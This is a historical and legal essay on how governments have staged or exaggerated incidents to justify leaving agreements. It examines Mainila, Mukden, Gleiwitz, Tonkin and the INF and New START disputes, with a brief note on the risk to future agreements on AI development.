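# Staged incidents as excuses for leaving arms control and AI agreements

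## What a manufactured incident is, and how agreements end

A manufactured incident is an event that a government stages, provokes, invents or knowingly misreports so that it can blame someone else. The incident gives the government a public reason for something it had decided to do for other reasons. Governments have mostly used such incidents to start wars, and sometimes to get out of agreements such as truces, non-aggression pacts and arms control treaties. Manufactured incidents could also threaten agreements on artificial intelligence, since a deal between rival states to hold back AI development would probably last only as long as each believed the other was keeping it.

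Sweden's war with Russia in 1788 began with a manufactured incident. King Gustav III wanted a quick victory to win back favour at home, although the two countries had no serious quarrel (Lappalainen, 2016, *Gustav III's Russian War, 1788–90*). The constitution required him to get the consent of the Estates (the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament) for an aggressive war, and according to *A History of Sweden* he knew he could never get it. On 27 June a major named Jägerhorn told a lieutenant of the border guard at Puumala, on the Finnish frontier, that the Russians were on the move. Almost at once a peasant arrived from the Russian side and said they had already crossed. Before dawn shots came from the far bank of the strait, and the lieutenant reported Russian fire. Within days Swedish troops were besieging a Russian fortress, and Gustav had sent Catherine II an ultimatum that would have moved the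 border to about thirty kilometres from St Petersburg.

Lappalainen concludes that Jägerhorn arranged both the peasant and the shooting, most likely on orders from the king. In the popular version, Swedes dressed in Russian uniforms, but Lappalainen is not sure that any Swedish soldier saw a Russian that night, or anyone dressed as one. Noise and gunfire in the dark may have been enough. Jägerhorn seems to have fooled the lieutenant too, so the lieutenant's report, which the ultimatum was based on, was probably honest.

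### Four kinds of manufactured incident

Puumala was a false flag, an act that one party carries out to make another appear responsible. An article in The Conversation traces the term to pirates, who flew friendly flags to get close to merchant ships. The Soviet shelling at Mainila in 1939, which Moscow blamed on Finland, was also a false flag. Operation Northwoods, a proposal to kill Americans and blame Castro, would have been another, but the Kennedy administration rejected it.

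A provoked attack is different because the other side really does shoot. Gustav also tried to provoke one. He needed the Russians to begin, so his brother, who commanded the fleet, had strict orders not to fire first, but the Russian squadron avoided a battle, as Högman recounts on his website on Swedish military history. The weakness of provocation is that the opponent has to cooperate. When it works, investigators can prove beyond doubt who fired and still not know who wanted the shooting.

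An invented event leaves nothing to investigate. In the months before the invasion of Poland in 1939, German newspapers reported that Poles had shot at three German passenger planes. *Going to War and Going Ahead with the Law* (Nafziger, 2014) includes this among several bogus headlines. Inventing an event takes little effort, but the accuser can't produce physical evidence such as a crater or a body.

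The last kind starts from a real event, which the accuser knowingly blames on the wrong party or exaggerates beyond what the evidence supports. A secret society in Belgrade organised the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, but Austria-Hungary could not tie the Serbian government directly to the plot. It still sent Serbia ten demands with forty-eight hours to answer, and on Nafziger's reading it drafted them so that Serbia would refuse. Serbia accepted most of them, refused to let Austrian officials take part in the judicial inquiry, and offered arbitration on whatever remained. Even the German Kaiser thought Serbia had largely complied, but Austria-Hungary declared war anyway. There was some circumstantial evidence of indirect Serbian complicity, so I would call this exaggeration rather than invention, but it shows that a government can use an event it did not cause as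 an excuse for war.

### Honest error: the Gulf of Tonkin

None of these covers a government that accuses another in good faith and is wrong. The standard example is the attack that American destroyers reported in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964, though the error is hard to separate from what officials did with it.

Two days earlier, North Vietnamese torpedo boats really had attacked the destroyer *Maddox*, which was gathering signals intelligence off their coast while South Vietnamese commandos raided nearby islands. On 4 August a Marine listening post intercepted part of a message telling three boats, one of which was damaged and waiting for a tow, to prepare for military operations. The message named no target, but the post warned the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, of a possible attack. Hanyok adds in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, his history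 for the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals intelligence agency), that the Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" can also mean a long movement or voyage. A Navy station in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling, but it gave its version a lower priority, so that version went out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

The crews were expecting torpedo boats. Their radar showed contacts that appeared, held for a few sweeps and vanished. The *Turner Joy* fired over 300 rounds at them. Sonar operators reported more than two dozen torpedoes, but they were hearing the noise of the ships' own propellers reflecting off the rudders as the ships swerved to avoid the supposed torpedoes. Pilots overhead dropped flares and saw no boats. Within an hour the commander on the scene, Captain Herrick, signalled that the "entire action leaves many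 doubts" and suggested a search for wreckage in the morning.

President Johnson did not wait for that and approved air strikes within three hours of the end of the supposed battle. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report that they had "sacrificed two ships", and officials seized on it as proof. According to Hanyok, the translation combined two separate messages. On 7 August, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which authorised the president to use force in Southeast Asia.

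Hanyok concluded that no attack took place that night, and that NSA staff afterwards left nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of their summaries, keeping what fitted the Navy's account. He did not allege forgery or a conspiracy at all levels. Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, replied in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but rejected the charge of skewing. He wrote that the agency had sent its reporting to the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and that doubts had reached the president about a single word, which left unclear whether the North Vietnamese had sacrificed two "boats" or two "comrades." The October 1964 chronology that Hanyok relied on most was an internal history with few readers. Hanyok answered Giles in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), and the two sides never settled the matter.

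The night itself looks like a false alarm, since a commander who was faking an attack would hardly have cabled his doubts within the hour. If Hanyok is right about the summaries, some analysts then knowingly misreported what happened, though to back up the Navy rather than to provide a reason for war. Nafziger finds no evidence that Johnson staged anything. But a genuine mistake can serve as a pretext just as well as a fake, with much less risk to the people who use it, so whether this one did depends on what Johnson had already decided. Hanyok mentions a suggestion that Johnson saw the first warning as his chance to get a resolution through Congress.

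### The lawful ways out

A state that wants to leave a treaty usually has a legal way to do so. The simplest is to let the treaty expire, if it has an end date. Many arms control treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is the model. It allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must state what those events were. The withdrawing state judges its own interests, but it must give a written reason, and an incident can supply one.

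If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give twelve months' notice.

The remaining ground for leaving is a breach by the other side. Under Article 60, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the injured party to end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can do the same if they agree unanimously. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty easily could. The official British print of the Convention, FCDO (1980), defines a material breach as an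 unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a term "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's purpose. This is a fairly high bar, and a late declaration or a missed meeting would not normally meet it.

A state that invokes a breach must also notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and then wait at least three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. A state that staged the other side's violation gains no rights from it under Article 60, which covers only breaches that another party actually committed. If the staging is exposed, the state loses its legal ground for leaving, and its departure may itself count as an unlawful repudiation.

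Ceasefires usually have far fewer rules about how a party can leave. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969* applies to written agreements between states, so it doesn't cover a truce with an armed group or one that two leaders settle over the phone. Even a written ceasefire between states may have no notice period and nobody to rule on complaints. Under the older Hague Regulations of 1907, a party can denounce an armistice after a serious violation and, in urgent cases, start fighting again immediately. That makes sense for soldiers who may be under attack, but it also means that an alleged attack can end a ceasefire within hours.

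A well-drafted agreement can still fail. The 1954 ceasefire in Vietnam had a dividing line, regrouping zones and a supervisory commission of Canadians, Indians and Poles. But the Saigon government and the United States had not accepted it, the commission was ineffective, and systematic violations went without redress, as Nafziger describes. Such an agreement becomes a conditional truce, in which each side restrains itself only as long as the other does, so either side can claim the right to shoot by saying the other shot first.

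### If a state can leave lawfully, why would it want an incident?

A government can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving three months' written notice, while faking an attack requires accomplices who might talk. A government might still stage an incident because notice gives the other side time to prepare, and because some agreements have no convenient exit. I think the larger reason is that legal withdrawal only releases a state from its promise. It does not oblige anyone to go along with what the state does next, and different people can withhold different kinds of support.

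A government's own citizens can withhold their votes, refuse to enlist or lose patience. The Conversation's article appeared shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when American officials were warning of a staged Russian provocation. It argued that any such provocation would be aimed at Russians rather than foreigners. Surveys at the time found that most Russians opposed an invasion, though many also disliked NATO. The article added that a cynical public may suspect the incident was staged, which would make it backfire.

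Officials, legislators and officers can withhold consent, money and obedience. While Gustav's army waited outside the Russian-held town of Hamina, officers began to ask whether he had started an offensive war without the Riksdag's consent. By early August he had to order a retreat. Then 113 officers signed a declaration at Anjala, and the mutiny temporarily halted Sweden's war effort. The officers had other grievances, including supplies, so doubts about Puumala were not the only cause, but within about six weeks the pretext had failed with the people it was meant to persuade. Congress was much more willing to go along in 1964. Only two senators voted against the resolution, and by 1968 Johnson had more than half a million troops in Vietnam. Senator William Fulbright, who had steered the resolution through the Senate, later said he had been "hoodwinked".

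Allies can refuse troops, weapons or diplomatic cover, and Austria moved in 1914 only after Germany had promised it unconditional support. An opponent's defensive alliances normally apply when the opponent is attacked, so who fired first can decide how many enemies a state faces. Denmark, Russia's ally, still declared war on Sweden in August 1788, although Sweden claimed that Russia had fired first. Neutral states can withhold trade, credit and votes at the United Nations, or join in sanctions.

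A court can decline to find that the exit was lawful, but its ruling may come years later, probably too late to matter much. Under the Vienna Convention, a dispute over an alleged breach goes to a conciliation commission if the parties have not settled it within twelve months. The commission then has another twelve months to report, and its report is not binding. The government that left may need its pretext to hold up for only a few weeks, in front of a parliament and one ally.

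### Counting the ones that worked

This evidence covers only the fabrications that somebody exposed. A perfect one would be recorded as a genuine attack, so nobody knows how many others there are. The known cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because defeated governments lose control of their archives, while governments that win can keep theirs closed.

Exposure can also come very late. Hanyok finished his study in 2001 and published it in a classified journal. The NSA released it in December 2005, more than forty years after the event. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), the agency did so only after press reports that senior officials were blocking the release because they feared comparisons with the 2003 case against Iraq. By then the resolution had not been in force for over thirty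 years. Tonkin counts as an exposed case, but it had fully succeeded as a means of getting authority from Congress.

People also allege false flags far more often than they can prove them. The Conversation's article lists the sinking of the USS *Maine* in 1898 and the Gulf of Tonkin incident among the claims with weak evidence. A list of every alleged case would include many accidents and mistakes, but a list of only proven cases would miss any incident staged well enough to escape proof. Any success rate calculated from the historical record, high or low, is therefore very unreliable. Individual cases are a better guide when the documents show who believed the story and for how long.

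## Archives: staged incidents and broken pacts, 1931 to 1939

The Soviet Union used the shelling of Mainila as its excuse to leave a non-aggression pact with Finland. Mainila was a Soviet village about 800 metres from the Finnish border, on the Karelian Isthmus north-west of Leningrad (now St Petersburg). Seven shells exploded near it on the afternoon of 26 November 1939. The Soviet Union blamed Finland, renounced the pact on 28 November and invaded on 30 November. The two sides wrote five diplomatic notes during those days, and Finland published all of them in 1940. Soviet newspapers had already printed the first three, including the Finnish reply, so the wording is not in doubt.

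### A pact with almost no early exit

The *Treaty of Non-Aggression between the Soviet Union and Finland* (1932) guaranteed the existing frontier and committed each country to refrain from aggression against the other. It initially ran for three years and renewed automatically unless a party gave six months' notice, but a 1934 protocol kept it in force until the end of 1945. The only early exit was in Article II, which let a party denounce the pact without notice if the other attacked a third country. Finland could arguably have used this article after Soviet troops invaded eastern Poland in September 1939. But Finland itself had attacked nobody, so a Soviet government that wanted to leave the pact before 1946 had to accuse Finland of breaking it.

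Even then it could not simply leave. Under Article V, the two countries had to take any dispute that diplomats could not settle to a joint conciliation commission. The article specifically included disputes over "whether the mutual undertaking as to non-aggression has or has not been violated".

Two other agreements dealt with border incidents, as the League of Nations (1939) set out in its report on the war. Under the first, each government appointed a frontier commissioner for the Karelian Isthmus in 1928. The two commissioners were to jointly settle border incidents, including shots across the line, as quickly as possible. In 1933 the Soviet Union and several of its neighbours signed the second, a convention that defined the first state to invade another as the aggressor. An annex ruled out frontier incidents as a justification, and the aim, according to the preamble, was to define aggression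 so exactly that nobody would have a pretext for it. Soviet diplomats had played a decisive part in preparing the convention, which Finland joined in 1934.

### From the shelling to the invasion

In October 1939 Moscow invited Finland to talks about territory. It wanted the border moved further from Leningrad, some islands, and a lease on the Hanko peninsula for a naval base, and it offered land in Eastern Karelia in exchange. Finland made counter-proposals, but the talks ended without a deal on 13 November. Russian archives that opened in the 1990s contain detailed plans for an attack, ready by the end of November, and a report on the Red Army's invasion preparations dated the day before the shelling. Plans alone don't prove a decision, since general staffs plan for many wars that never happen, but the speed of what followed also suggests that Moscow had already decided to attack.

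On the evening of 26 November 1939, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accused Finnish artillery of firing seven shots at Soviet troops at 3.45 p.m., killing four men and wounding nine (Molotov, 1939, *Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs*). He wrote that he did not want to exaggerate the incident, which might be due to poor leadership on the Finnish side, and asked Finland to pull its troops on the Isthmus back 20 to 25 kilometres. In a summary that Maddox (2016) quotes in *How to Start a War*, the British War Cabinet thought it "highly probable that the incident had been foreseen", noting that the Soviet government had the protest ready by 8.30 p.m.

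By the next morning, Soviet newspapers were reporting angry workers' meetings all over the country. It is hard to see how anyone could have organised and written up so many meetings overnight without preparation. Moscow announced an investigation, but only by its own side. According to Pravda's *Outrageous Provocation of Finnish Warmongers* (1939), the Leningrad military district sent one of its staff colonels to the scene.

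In a note dated 27 November, the Finnish minister in Moscow rejected the Soviet protest and suggested that Soviet gunners had caused an accident during firing practice (Yrjö-Koskinen, 1939, *Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow*). This explanation gave Moscow a way to drop the matter without admitting anything. The minister also offered talks on withdrawing both sides' troops and proposed that the frontier commissioners hold a joint inquiry under the 1928 agreement. The American chargé d'affaires reported that the note went to Molotov shortly after midnight (Thurston, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*).

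Molotov answered on 28 November and did not mention the joint inquiry. He called the accident theory an attempt to mislead public opinion. He argued that a mutual withdrawal was absurd because Soviet troops would have to move back into the suburbs of Leningrad, while the Finns were 32 kilometres from a city of three and a half million people. He then declared the Soviet Union released from the pact "as from to-day".

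Molotov mainly alleged that Finland had breached the pact by concentrating troops near Leningrad and refusing to move them after the shelling. The argument was weak because the pact defined aggression as an act of violence against the other country's territory or independence, and stationing soldiers at home is not one. The shelling allowed him to present an ordinary deployment as part of an attack. He did not mention Article V either.

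Finland asked, in Yrjö-Koskinen's note of 29 November, for a conciliation commission to meet at once, or for neutral arbitration if Moscow preferred. It also offered to withdraw all troops on the Isthmus, except border guards and customs officials, far enough from Leningrad that nobody could call them a threat to the city. This was close to what Moscow had demanded three days earlier. But Molotov had already broken off relations, citing further Finnish attacks, and according to the League the Finns could not deliver their note in time.

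Soviet troops crossed the border at eight the next morning, and Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki and Viipuri. The official reason was "fresh armed provocations" during the night. Nobody knows for certain how the Soviet government would have answered the last Finnish offer, but on 4 December it rejected a proposal for new talks that Finland sent through the Swedish minister.

### Where the shells came from

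The evidence from the day itself is Finnish. Border guards recorded the shots in their official log as they happened. They saw the shells land on the Soviet side, beyond an open field, and heard seven shots between 3.45 and 4.05 p.m. Soviet time. From the sound, they estimated that the gun was one and a half to two kilometres south-east of the explosions, on Soviet territory. Finland also denied having any guns in position to fire across the border. Marshal Mannerheim, who chaired its defence council, said in a signed statement that the closest light battery was 20 kilometres from the frontier, that the heavy artillery was at least 50 kilometres away, and that the troops had been at church that Sunday afternoon. A footnote to Thurston's telegram summarises his statement.

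This account comes from Finland, the accused party, and locating a gun by ear is inexact. But Finland asked for a joint inquiry that could have checked its account, and it would have been strange for a government to do that if it knew its own artillery had fired. The Soviet notes included a time, a number of shots and a casualty count, but no evidence of where the shells had come from.

The evidence that has emerged since is suggestive but thin. The notes of Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief in Leningrad, show that he was busy preparing for the war. In 1985 a retired general told the Russian writer Igor Bunich that his group had been testing a secret new projectile at Mainila, with precise orders on where and how to fire it. He died the following year and could not be questioned further. If his story is true, the men at the gun may have thought they were testing a weapon, much as the Swedish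 lieutenant at Puumala seems to have believed his own report. In 1994 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the war had resulted from Stalin's aggressive policy, but this acknowledgment did not address the shelling. Historians generally accept that the Red Army fired the shells, and the evidence supports them, although it does not include a written order to stage an incident.

### The League's answer

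Finland appealed to the League on 3 December. Molotov refused to take part, claiming that the Soviet Union was not at war with Finland. It had just signed a treaty of friendship with a "Democratic Republic of Finland", a government of Finnish communists it had set up in a village near the border. The League therefore worked from Finnish documents and communiqués from Tass, the Soviet news agency, and gave its decision on 14 December, eighteen days after the shelling.

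The League of Nations Assembly did not say in its conclusions who fired at Mainila, referring only to "frontier incidents or alleged frontier incidents". It did not need to settle the question, because the Soviet Union had ignored the proposal for a joint inquiry and skipped the conciliation that the pact required. The 1933 convention also barred Moscow from using even a genuine frontier incident as an excuse for invading. The League therefore found that the Soviet Union had denounced the pact "without legal justification", and its Council expelled the country the same day.

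The pact's rule that alleged violations go to a commission is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone drafting an agreement, because it let outsiders judge the Soviet departure without first proving who fired. But they could not reverse it. The Assembly urged members to send Finland aid, but the war went on until March 1940, when Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory, according to the Hoover Institution.

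### Russian writers reopen the question

For about twenty years after Yeltsin's statement, few people in Russia disputed the matter. Then, in 2015, the historians Rat'kovskii and Khodiakov wrote on the history portal of the state-supported Russian Military Historical Society that the origin of the shots was an open question. A year later, Ivan Zatsarin wrote on the same site that either side could have fired them, and that countries that treat Russia as an enemy bring trouble on themselves.

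Others went further. In July 2017 Leonid Maslovskii claimed on the website of the Defence Ministry's television channel that Finland had started the war to test the Red Army on Germany's behalf. That December a writer named Rozhin argued that Finland staged the shelling to provoke an invasion, because Western countries had promised to help it. He says documents prove this, but he doesn't cite them properly, so readers can't check them. His theory also fits badly with the fact that Finland spent those four days asking for inquiries and offering to pull back.

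In January 2018 a Russian journalist asked Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov which side had shelled Mainila. Lavrov suggested that a joint committee of historians look into such disputed questions. Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, replied that historians from both countries had already examined the shelling adequately. Russian opinion varies, and a 2019 article on the news site Gazeta.ru said that many researchers now saw the shelling as a planned Soviet provocation. Still, writers on state-backed sites have made a largely settled case look disputed again without producing evidence that others can test.

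### Mukden: an inquiry that took a year

Finland never got the inquiry it asked for, and the one China got after the explosion at Mukden (now Shenyang) in September 1931 had little effect on what Japan did.

Japan's treaties ruled out seizing Chinese territory. As a League member, it had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, judicial settlement or an inquiry by the Council, and wait three months after the outcome before going to war. It had also promised to respect China's territorial integrity in the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922 and renounced war in the Pact of Paris of 1928.

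The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, decided to break these promises. Its officers planned the takeover without the approval of the cabinet in Tokyo, so they needed the incident to convince their own government as well as foreigners. On the night of 18 September a Japanese operative set off explosives on the Japanese-controlled South Manchuria Railway, causing slight damage. Japanese inspectors held a sham investigation and blamed Chinese nationalists, and the army went on to occupy Manchuria and set up a puppet state called Manchukuo.

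China appealed to the League. In December 1931 the Council, with Japan's agreement, created a commission of inquiry under Lord Lytton, a British politician. The commission published its report in October 1932, more than a year after the explosion and seven months after Manchukuo was founded.

The Hoover Institution writes that the report exposed Japanese culpability, which slightly overstates what the commission found. The commissioners accepted that an explosion had occurred on or near the line, but did not say who had set the charge. They noted that the next southbound train had still arrived on time. They concluded that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though they allowed that officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves.

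That was still enough to undermine Japan's legal position. Unlike Molotov, the Japanese government had not renounced any treaty. It claimed to be acting in self-defence and therefore keeping its promises. In February 1933 the League's Assembly rejected that claim, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League. Japan lost some standing abroad because of the finding, but China did not get its territory back.

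### Gleiwitz: the pact was already gone

Germany renounced its non-aggression declaration with Poland four months before the staged raid at Gleiwitz. The two countries had signed the ten-year declaration in January 1934, and Hitler denounced it on 28 April 1939, saying that Poland had broken it by entering into an agreement with Britain. That agreement was real and public, so Germany did not need to stage an incident to claim a breach. Writers often put Gleiwitz next to Mainila, but the two did not serve the same legal purpose. The dates also don't support Maddox's claim that Hitler used the staged attacks as proof of "treaty-invalidating" Polish provocations.

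Germany's leaders had planned the invasion many months earlier, but in August they lacked a reason to attack. The Pact of Paris still bound Germany, and self-defence was the obvious excuse. On the evening of 31 August, a small team under Alfred Naujocks, an officer in the SS security service, seized the radio station in Gleiwitz, a German town near the border, and broadcast a message in Polish. The team failed to connect to the national network, so only listeners around Gleiwitz heard it. They left a body behind as evidence of a Polish raid. The Hoover Institution says the dead man was an innocent local whom the Gestapo had killed for the purpose, while Maddox says he was a Polish resistance fighter taken from a prison.

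The Nazi Party's newspaper reported a Polish raid anyway. The Germans staged some two dozen similar incidents, and on 1 September Hitler cited Polish attacks along the border. Maddox says Hitler referred to Gleiwitz, but other accounts say he spoke only of the incidents as a group. The invasion began within hours of the Gleiwitz incident, too soon for anyone to propose an inquiry. Britain and France declared war two days later, so the story had failed to persuade the governments that mattered most to Poland. Maddox admits that nobody can measure its effect on Germans, who had been hearing anti-Polish propaganda for months. Much of the detail comes from Naujocks himself, in evidence for the Nuremberg trials and later in a book.

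### Maddox's eight cases

Maddox places Gleiwitz and Mainila in a longer history of what he calls strategic provocation, "the use of deceptive tactics to instigate violence against one's own state". He describes eight cases but gives no rule for choosing them. Three are American: the Barbary Coast in 1801, Florida from 1810, and Mexico in 1845 and 1846. The others are Poland and Finland in 1939, Kosovo from 1987, Rwanda in 1994 and Georgia in 2008.

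Maddox finds ten recurring tactics, though not every case has all ten. A leader tells his people that they are victims and makes demands the other side cannot meet. Low-level military activity along the border confuses observers, and troops are in place before the incident. Afterwards the leader immediately condemns the enemy and attacks before anyone can examine the incident closely. Maddox adds four background conditions: a desire to expand, ethnic tension, an unclear border, and a compliant press. The incident at Mainila, a village he mistakenly puts in Finland, fits much of this pattern.

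Some of Maddox's other cases fit his definition poorly. In West Florida, settlers sympathetic to the United States stormed a Spanish fort, so the violence was not against the provoking side. On Rwanda, he accepts that nobody knows who shot down the president's plane, but he follows researchers who think Hutu extremists did it to set off the massacre of the Tutsis.

The choice of cases causes a bigger problem. In all eight, the war, killing or seizure of territory went ahead, so they can't show how often provocation works. They also can't support Maddox's claim that the ten tactics are "useful predictive indicators", because he did not look at crises in which the same signs appeared but nobody staged an incident. As an invented example, suppose governments stage incidents in 5 of 100 border crises. Troops mass beforehand in all 5, but also in 50 of the other 95. An analyst who raised the alarm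 at every build-up would catch every staged incident, but only 5 of the 55 alarms, about 9 percent, would be right.

He does mention some failures in passing. President Polk tried twice to provoke a war with Mexico before he succeeded. He sent 4,000 soldiers to Corpus Christi, but the Mexicans did not attack. He then sent an envoy with an offensive demand to buy California, but Mexico refused to receive him. On the third attempt, American troops marched into disputed land near the Rio Grande, and Mexican cavalry killed eleven of them. Counting only the attempt that led to war would give one success in one attempt instead of one in three.

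The most interesting failure is from 1697, when English colonists on the Potomac had a treaty with the Piscataway people. That July a man called Esquire Tom and several companions attacked an Englishwoman and her three children in Virginia, and the colonists assumed that the Piscataway were responsible. Governor Nicholson ordered an investigation instead of a reprisal. The suspects told a court that Tom was working for the Iroquois, who wanted the English and the Piscataway to fight each other. Nicholson dealt with the individuals and did not punish the Piscataway as a people. Some of the first confessions came from men threatened with immediate hanging, so the Iroquois plot is not certain. Nicholson did not need to be sure of it, because he had not already decided on a war and could wait for the facts.

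### The decision came first

The accusers in 1931 and 1939 did not want to wait before acting. The evidence that they had already decided to attack is strongest for Gleiwitz, where the invasion plan was months old. For Mainila, the evidence is the military preparations, the speed of the protest and Moscow's refusal to investigate its own complaint. At Mukden, only the army, and not the cabinet, had decided to attack.

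Faster investigation would probably have changed nothing at Mainila. Finland's rebuttal went to Molotov about a day and a half after the shells fell, and he renounced the pact less than a day later. Proof that Germany had staged the Gleiwitz incident came only after its defeat, but earlier proof would hardly have stopped Hitler, whose own men had faked the excuse for the invasion. Mukden is the one case where early exposure might have helped, because it could have strengthened ministers in Tokyo who had not chosen the war. By the time Lytton reported, those ministers were out of office and Japan had recognised Manchukuo.

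## Compliance records: how states have left arms control agreements

Nobody has shown that a manufactured incident played a part in any major exit from nuclear arms control this century. The governments that left accused the other side of cheating, gave notice, or let the agreement run out. Some of the accusations were true and others doubtful. Governments have also made accusations with false evidence, but mostly for reasons other than leaving an arms control agreement. Iraq in 2003 is a partial exception, because the agreement at stake was a ceasefire with disarmament terms.

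### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles for ships or aircraft, which could even be tested on land from a fixed launcher used only for testing. The United States accused Russia of using this exception to hide a banned missile. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the text of a 2018 press briefing, describes two sets of flights. Russia first flew a cruise missile called the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly the banned distance from a mobile launcher.

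The charge therefore depended on proving that both launchers had fired the same missile. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that proof would require methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios back in flight. Intelligence agencies rarely publish such material because doing so would show the other side what they can intercept.

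The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the United States took years to be sure that Russia had broken the treaty. Russia began testing the missile in 2008, but at first it could have been a permitted type for ships or aircraft. US officials told Congress about their concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013, and made the accusation public in July 2014 in the State Department's annual compliance report. The department writes that report with the agreement of the intelligence agencies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). That gives it some weight, but it still comes from the government making the accusation. The 2014 edition did not name the missile or cite any evidence.

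Russia denied the allegations and complained that it had nothing specific to answer. The United States later said it had privately given Moscow the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. In late 2017 it published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged for the first time that the missile existed, but said it could not reach the banned range. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without progress. On-site inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to send inspectors.

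Russia made accusations of its own. It objected to American armed drones and to the target missiles used in missile defence tests, but its most substantial complaint was that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Coats called Russia's accusations false, but the one about the launchers was at least arguable. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher on land, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said that the launchers in Romania were configured differently.

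In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. On 23 January Russia held a display anyway, at a military theme park outside Moscow, and no NATO country sent anyone. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* reported a launcher armed with four of the missiles. But The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) noted that visitors could see only the launcher and a canister, with the missile shown on slides. The Russians said that the 9M729 was half a metre longer than an older missile because it had a bigger warhead and a different guidance system, and that its range was 480 kilometres.

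American officials replied, correctly, that a canister could not show the missile's range. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, so even observing one flight would probably not settle the matter. But Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, thought the Americans could contradict one claim from the briefing. A Russian general had said that all surface-to-surface missiles tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had stayed within the treaty limit. Podvig wrote that if the American account was right, Washington should say plainly that this claim was false or explain which flights it omitted, though he did not expect Washington to do either.

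Better public evidence appeared six years after the treaty ended. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres (*Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its figures need support from other sources. Reuters examined images of debris from Lapaiivka, a village in western Ukraine more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, and found 9M729 markings on two fragments. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, said the parts were consistent with how he expected the missile to look. That missile flew farther than Russia had said it could, unless Russia fired it from Belarus, which is much closer. The debris fits the American account much better than the Russian one, although Russia might have improved the design after 2019.

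So the accusation was well founded, but it does not fully explain why the United States left. The Obama administration made the same finding in 2014 and stayed in the treaty. Jim Mattis, President Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage. When Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he cited both the violation and the absence from the treaty of China, which was building many missiles of this kind. A real violation can also be a pretext if a government would have left without it. Trump's reference to China suggests this may have been partly true here.

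The United States then followed the treaty's rules for leaving. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its participation and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### New START: a suspension, then an expiry date

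New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not allow American inspections of the country's nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

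Putin also cited recent drone attacks on Russia's long-range bomber bases. He said Western specialists had helped Ukraine with the drones, and that it was absurd for NATO countries to now ask to inspect the same bases. Drones had in fact reached the bomber base at Engels, hundreds of kilometres inside Russia, twice in December 2022. Nothing suggests that Russia staged the attacks, and Ukraine had an obvious motive, since Russia was using those bombers to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. But Putin gave no public proof that the United States had taken part. If he knew it had not, he was deliberately exaggerating a real event, though nobody outside the Russian government can show what he knew.

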